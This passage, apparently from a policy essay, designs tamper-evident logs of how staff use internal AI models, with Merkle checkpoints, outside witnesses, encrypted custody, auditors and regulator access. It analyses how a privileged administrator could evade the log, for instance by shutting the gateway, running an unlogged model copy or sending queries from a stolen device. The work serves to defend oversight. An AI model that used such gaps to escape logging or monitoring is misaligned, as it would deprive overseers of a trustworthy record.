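4. At 14:33, the gateway adds a randomised commitment for each of the past minute's entries to a Merkle tree and signs a checkpoint. Outside witnesses check that the tree has only grown, then sign too.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
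|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 2,000,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds | 23 requests a second |
| Checkpoints a day | One a minute | 1,440 |
| Entries per checkpoint | 2,000,000 ÷ 1,440 | About 1,390 |
| Entries a year | 2,000,000 × 365 | 730 million |
| Inclusion proof | 30 hashes × 32 bytes | 960 bytes |
| Checkpoint hashes a year | 525,600 × 32 bytes | 17 MB |
| Prompts and answers a year | 730 million × 20 KB (assumed) | 14.6 TB |

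The proof needs 30 hashes because a tree with 30 levels can hold about 1.07 billion entries, while one with 29 can hold only 537 million. A year's text would fit on one large hard disk. If peak traffic were ten times the average, the gateway would have to handle 230 requests a second, close to the limit of Beshane's single machine. A real gateway would need several machines, and their operators would have to avoid the losses that Jing found with simultaneous writers.

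No outsider needs to hold everything.

| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | The latest checkpoint | Refuse to sign a rewritten log |
| Custodian | Encrypted entries, without the keys | Supply the originals if the company's copies disappear |
| Internal auditor | The keys, on equipment the administrator can't reach | Read entries and investigate people |
| Regulator | Copies of the checkpoints, and a legal right to demand entries | Check that an entry is genuine and penalise the company |

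A law firm could keep a spare set of keys in case the auditor lost theirs or came under pressure to destroy them.

The auditor can't read 2 million entries a day, and random checks find only widespread falsification. If 0.1% of entries were false, a random sample of 3,200 would include at least one with a probability of 96%, by a formula that Cankaya and colleagues give:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3,200 ≈ 0.96

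At five minutes per entry, those checks would take one person 267 hours. If an administrator falsified just 100 of a day's 2 million entries, the same sample would have only about a 15% chance of including any of them. The auditor therefore needs to concentrate on the riskiest activity, such as use of models without guardrails and anything administrators do.

Against this design, an administrator with full rights would do as follows on the five questions:

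1. Can the administrator change old entries? Not without detection. They could edit the company's copies, but the edits would contradict the checkpoints and the custodian's copies.
2. Can the administrator remove old entries or make them unreadable? No, because the custodian has copies and the auditor has the keys.
3. Can the administrator stop the recording? Yes. If they shut down the gateway, the checkpoints stop within a minute. They could also run an unlogged copy of the model, and only compute accounting or a record of who copied the weights might reveal it.
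4. Can the administrator write false entries? Sometimes. An invented answer would fail when the auditor ran the request again. A real query sent from a colleague's stolen device would pass.
5. Who would notice, and how soon? The witnesses would notice missing checkpoints within minutes. The auditor might spot unexplained computing time the next day. A small copy on a single server might escape everyone.

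The design also depends on nobody bribing or pressuring the custodian and the auditor together, since one has the entries and the other has the keys.

### Objections

Prompts at an AI company contain unreleased code and research plans, so managers will be reluctant to store them outside the company. In this design, the custodian holds only encrypted text and the witnesses hold only hashes. Agent Flight Recorder also gives each entry its own key, so the company can show an investigator three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. This works only if the company cooperates, because the system derives the keys in each batch from one shared key, and a court that obtained that key could open the whole batch.

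The shared key also complicates the duty to erase personal data. Deleting one entry's key doesn't erase the entry, because anyone with the shared key can recalculate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the company has to destroy or replace the shared key, but they don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR in every case. An alternative is to use an independent random key for each person and require the auditor's approval before anyone destroys one.

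Staff may dislike that someone can read everything they ask a model. An employee who wants to report misconduct might be afraid to ask a model for advice, and others might switch to outside chatbots, as bankers moved their conversations to WhatsApp. The effect is hard to estimate. The company could reduce it by keeping the contents away from line managers, logging every time an auditor opens an entry, and providing a separate channel for complaints. Switching to outside chatbots is also less of a concern here because the most dangerous internal models aren't available anywhere else.

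Logging costs little compared with OpenAI's monitors, which add about 20% to the computing cost of the models they watch. At 2 million requests a day, Agent Flight Recorder's entries would take up about 1 GB a day, not counting the encrypted text. The larger expenses would be investigators and the work lost when a fault in the log stops the models. A second custodian would reduce these stoppages but would also give someone another place to steal the log from.

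Theft is the hardest objection to answer. A year of a frontier model's answers would reveal the company's research and could help a competitor train its own model. With encryption, a thief would have to break into two organisations, but a hostile government might manage that. The company could delete most of the text after a year or two and keep only the names, times and commitments for longer. Later investigators would then know that someone had used the model but not what for, which may be an acceptable loss for routine work. The company should keep the text of administrators' sessions and of sessions with models without guardrails for longer.

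### What exists today

Companies could start with the parts that are already available.

| Requirement | Available today | Still needs engineering | Needs law or agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Services that log prompts and answers | Servers that an administrator can't reconfigure alone | Consent from an outsider for software changes |
| Copies of the weights | Software records of computing time | Current probes and network taps for whole data centres | Access to the building for an outside verifier |
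| Named person | Personal sign-in devices | Tracing actions through many agents | Rules on monitoring employees |
| Contents of an entry | Storage of full text | Exact re-runs of the largest models | Retention periods that respect privacy law |
| Recording before release | Databases that confirm each write | Doing it across many machines without losses | None |
| Outside checkpoints | Software for logs and witnesses | Witnesses reliable enough for business use | Contracts with witnesses |
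| Independent reader | Internal audit as a profession | Tools for searching millions of entries | A regulator's right to see entries, and protection for the auditor |

Existing laws could provide some of what the last column lists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, but let developers decide most of the contents. The guide recommends that developers state whether they log all interactions with internal models, how many people have each level of access, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. These details could help a malicious insider, so the guide suggests sending them to regulators confidentially.

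A regulator that receives such a statement still has to take the developer's word for it. If the developer attached its latest checkpoint to each report, the regulator could later demand particular entries and verify that nobody had changed them since. The checkpoint would add a few hundred bytes to the report and reveal little about the log's contents.
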